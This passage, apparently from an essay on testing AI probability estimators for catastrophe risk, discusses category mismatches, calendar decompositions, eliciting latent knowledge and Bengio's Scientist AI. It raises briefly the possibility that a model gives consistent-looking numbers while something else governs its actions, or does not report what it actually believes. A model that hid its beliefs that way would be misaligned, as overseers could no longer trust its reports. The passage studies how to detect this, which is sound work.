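So far I have assumed that the estimator uses "misuse" and "loss of control" as we do. But a model may represent the world in categories that don't match human ones, and must translate every question before answering it. Suppose an estimator sorts disasters by speed, and gives fast ones a probability of 4% and slow ones 2%. For disasters caused mainly by misuse, it counts three quarters of the fast ones and answers 3%. For those caused mainly by loss of control, it counts half of the fast ones and all of the slow ones and answers 4%. These two causes alone add up to 7%, although its estimate for all disasters is always 6%.

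The failed test may reveal a bad translation rather than an inconsistent forecast, but the people who use the estimates also ask about misuse and loss of control. If they divide a safety budget using 3% and 4%, they will be relying on contradictory numbers, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to someone trying to repair the estimator.

The tester can look for this problem by comparing kinds of decomposition, since dates and death tolls are less ambiguous than causes. If the estimates are consistent across periods but not across causes, the categories may be ambiguous. Unpacking and the pull towards equal shares would produce a similar pattern, so the tester should also run the calendar splits. If the estimates stay consistent across those, ambiguous categories become the more likely explanation, and defining the causes more precisely should reduce the inconsistency.

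A similar doubt applies to passing the test. Because a language model is trained on a great deal of writing about probability, it may be good at producing consistent numbers even if something quite different governs its other predictions and actions. It may also misinterpret a phrase in the same way every time. If it takes "AI-related disaster" to include any disaster in which someone used a computer, all its decompositions will give the same probability, but for the wrong event.

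Bengio and colleagues discuss this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it actually believes. Their main reply is that Scientist AI must put its reasoning into explicit sentences, and the Predictor must give each one a probability. An explanation that sounded plausible but didn't support its conclusion would then break the rules of probability and incur the training penalty. This helps only if the sentences mean the same thing to the Predictor as they do to us. They expect this to hold because the Predictor has to learn what a statement means from everything the statement helps to explain, including measurements, translations, and claims that follow from it or contradict it. A private meaning might fit a few of these but would be hard to reconcile with all of them. They propose testing for private meanings with paraphrases, translations, entailments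 and contradictions, and with pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect.

A tester can also compare an estimator's conditional estimate with the estimate it gives when the condition holds. Pres and colleagues describe a check of this kind for written reasoning, in which the tester changes the factor that the model identified as decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. In the running example, the probability of disaster given a serious gap in the safeguards is 0.06/0.2, or 30%. An estimator that gives this answer should also give about 30% in a new session where the background documents establish that such a gap exists, even though the question does not mention the gap. Skill at making numbers consistent helps less here, because nothing in the new session indicates what the earlier answer was. The documents must not give other information about the risk,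 which is difficult to arrange.

None of this addresses beliefs that a model can't put into words, and Bengio and colleagues concede that their design doesn't fully solve that problem either. If such beliefs affect the model's forecasts, they may eventually show up as answers that are consistent with each other but don't change when the evidence does.
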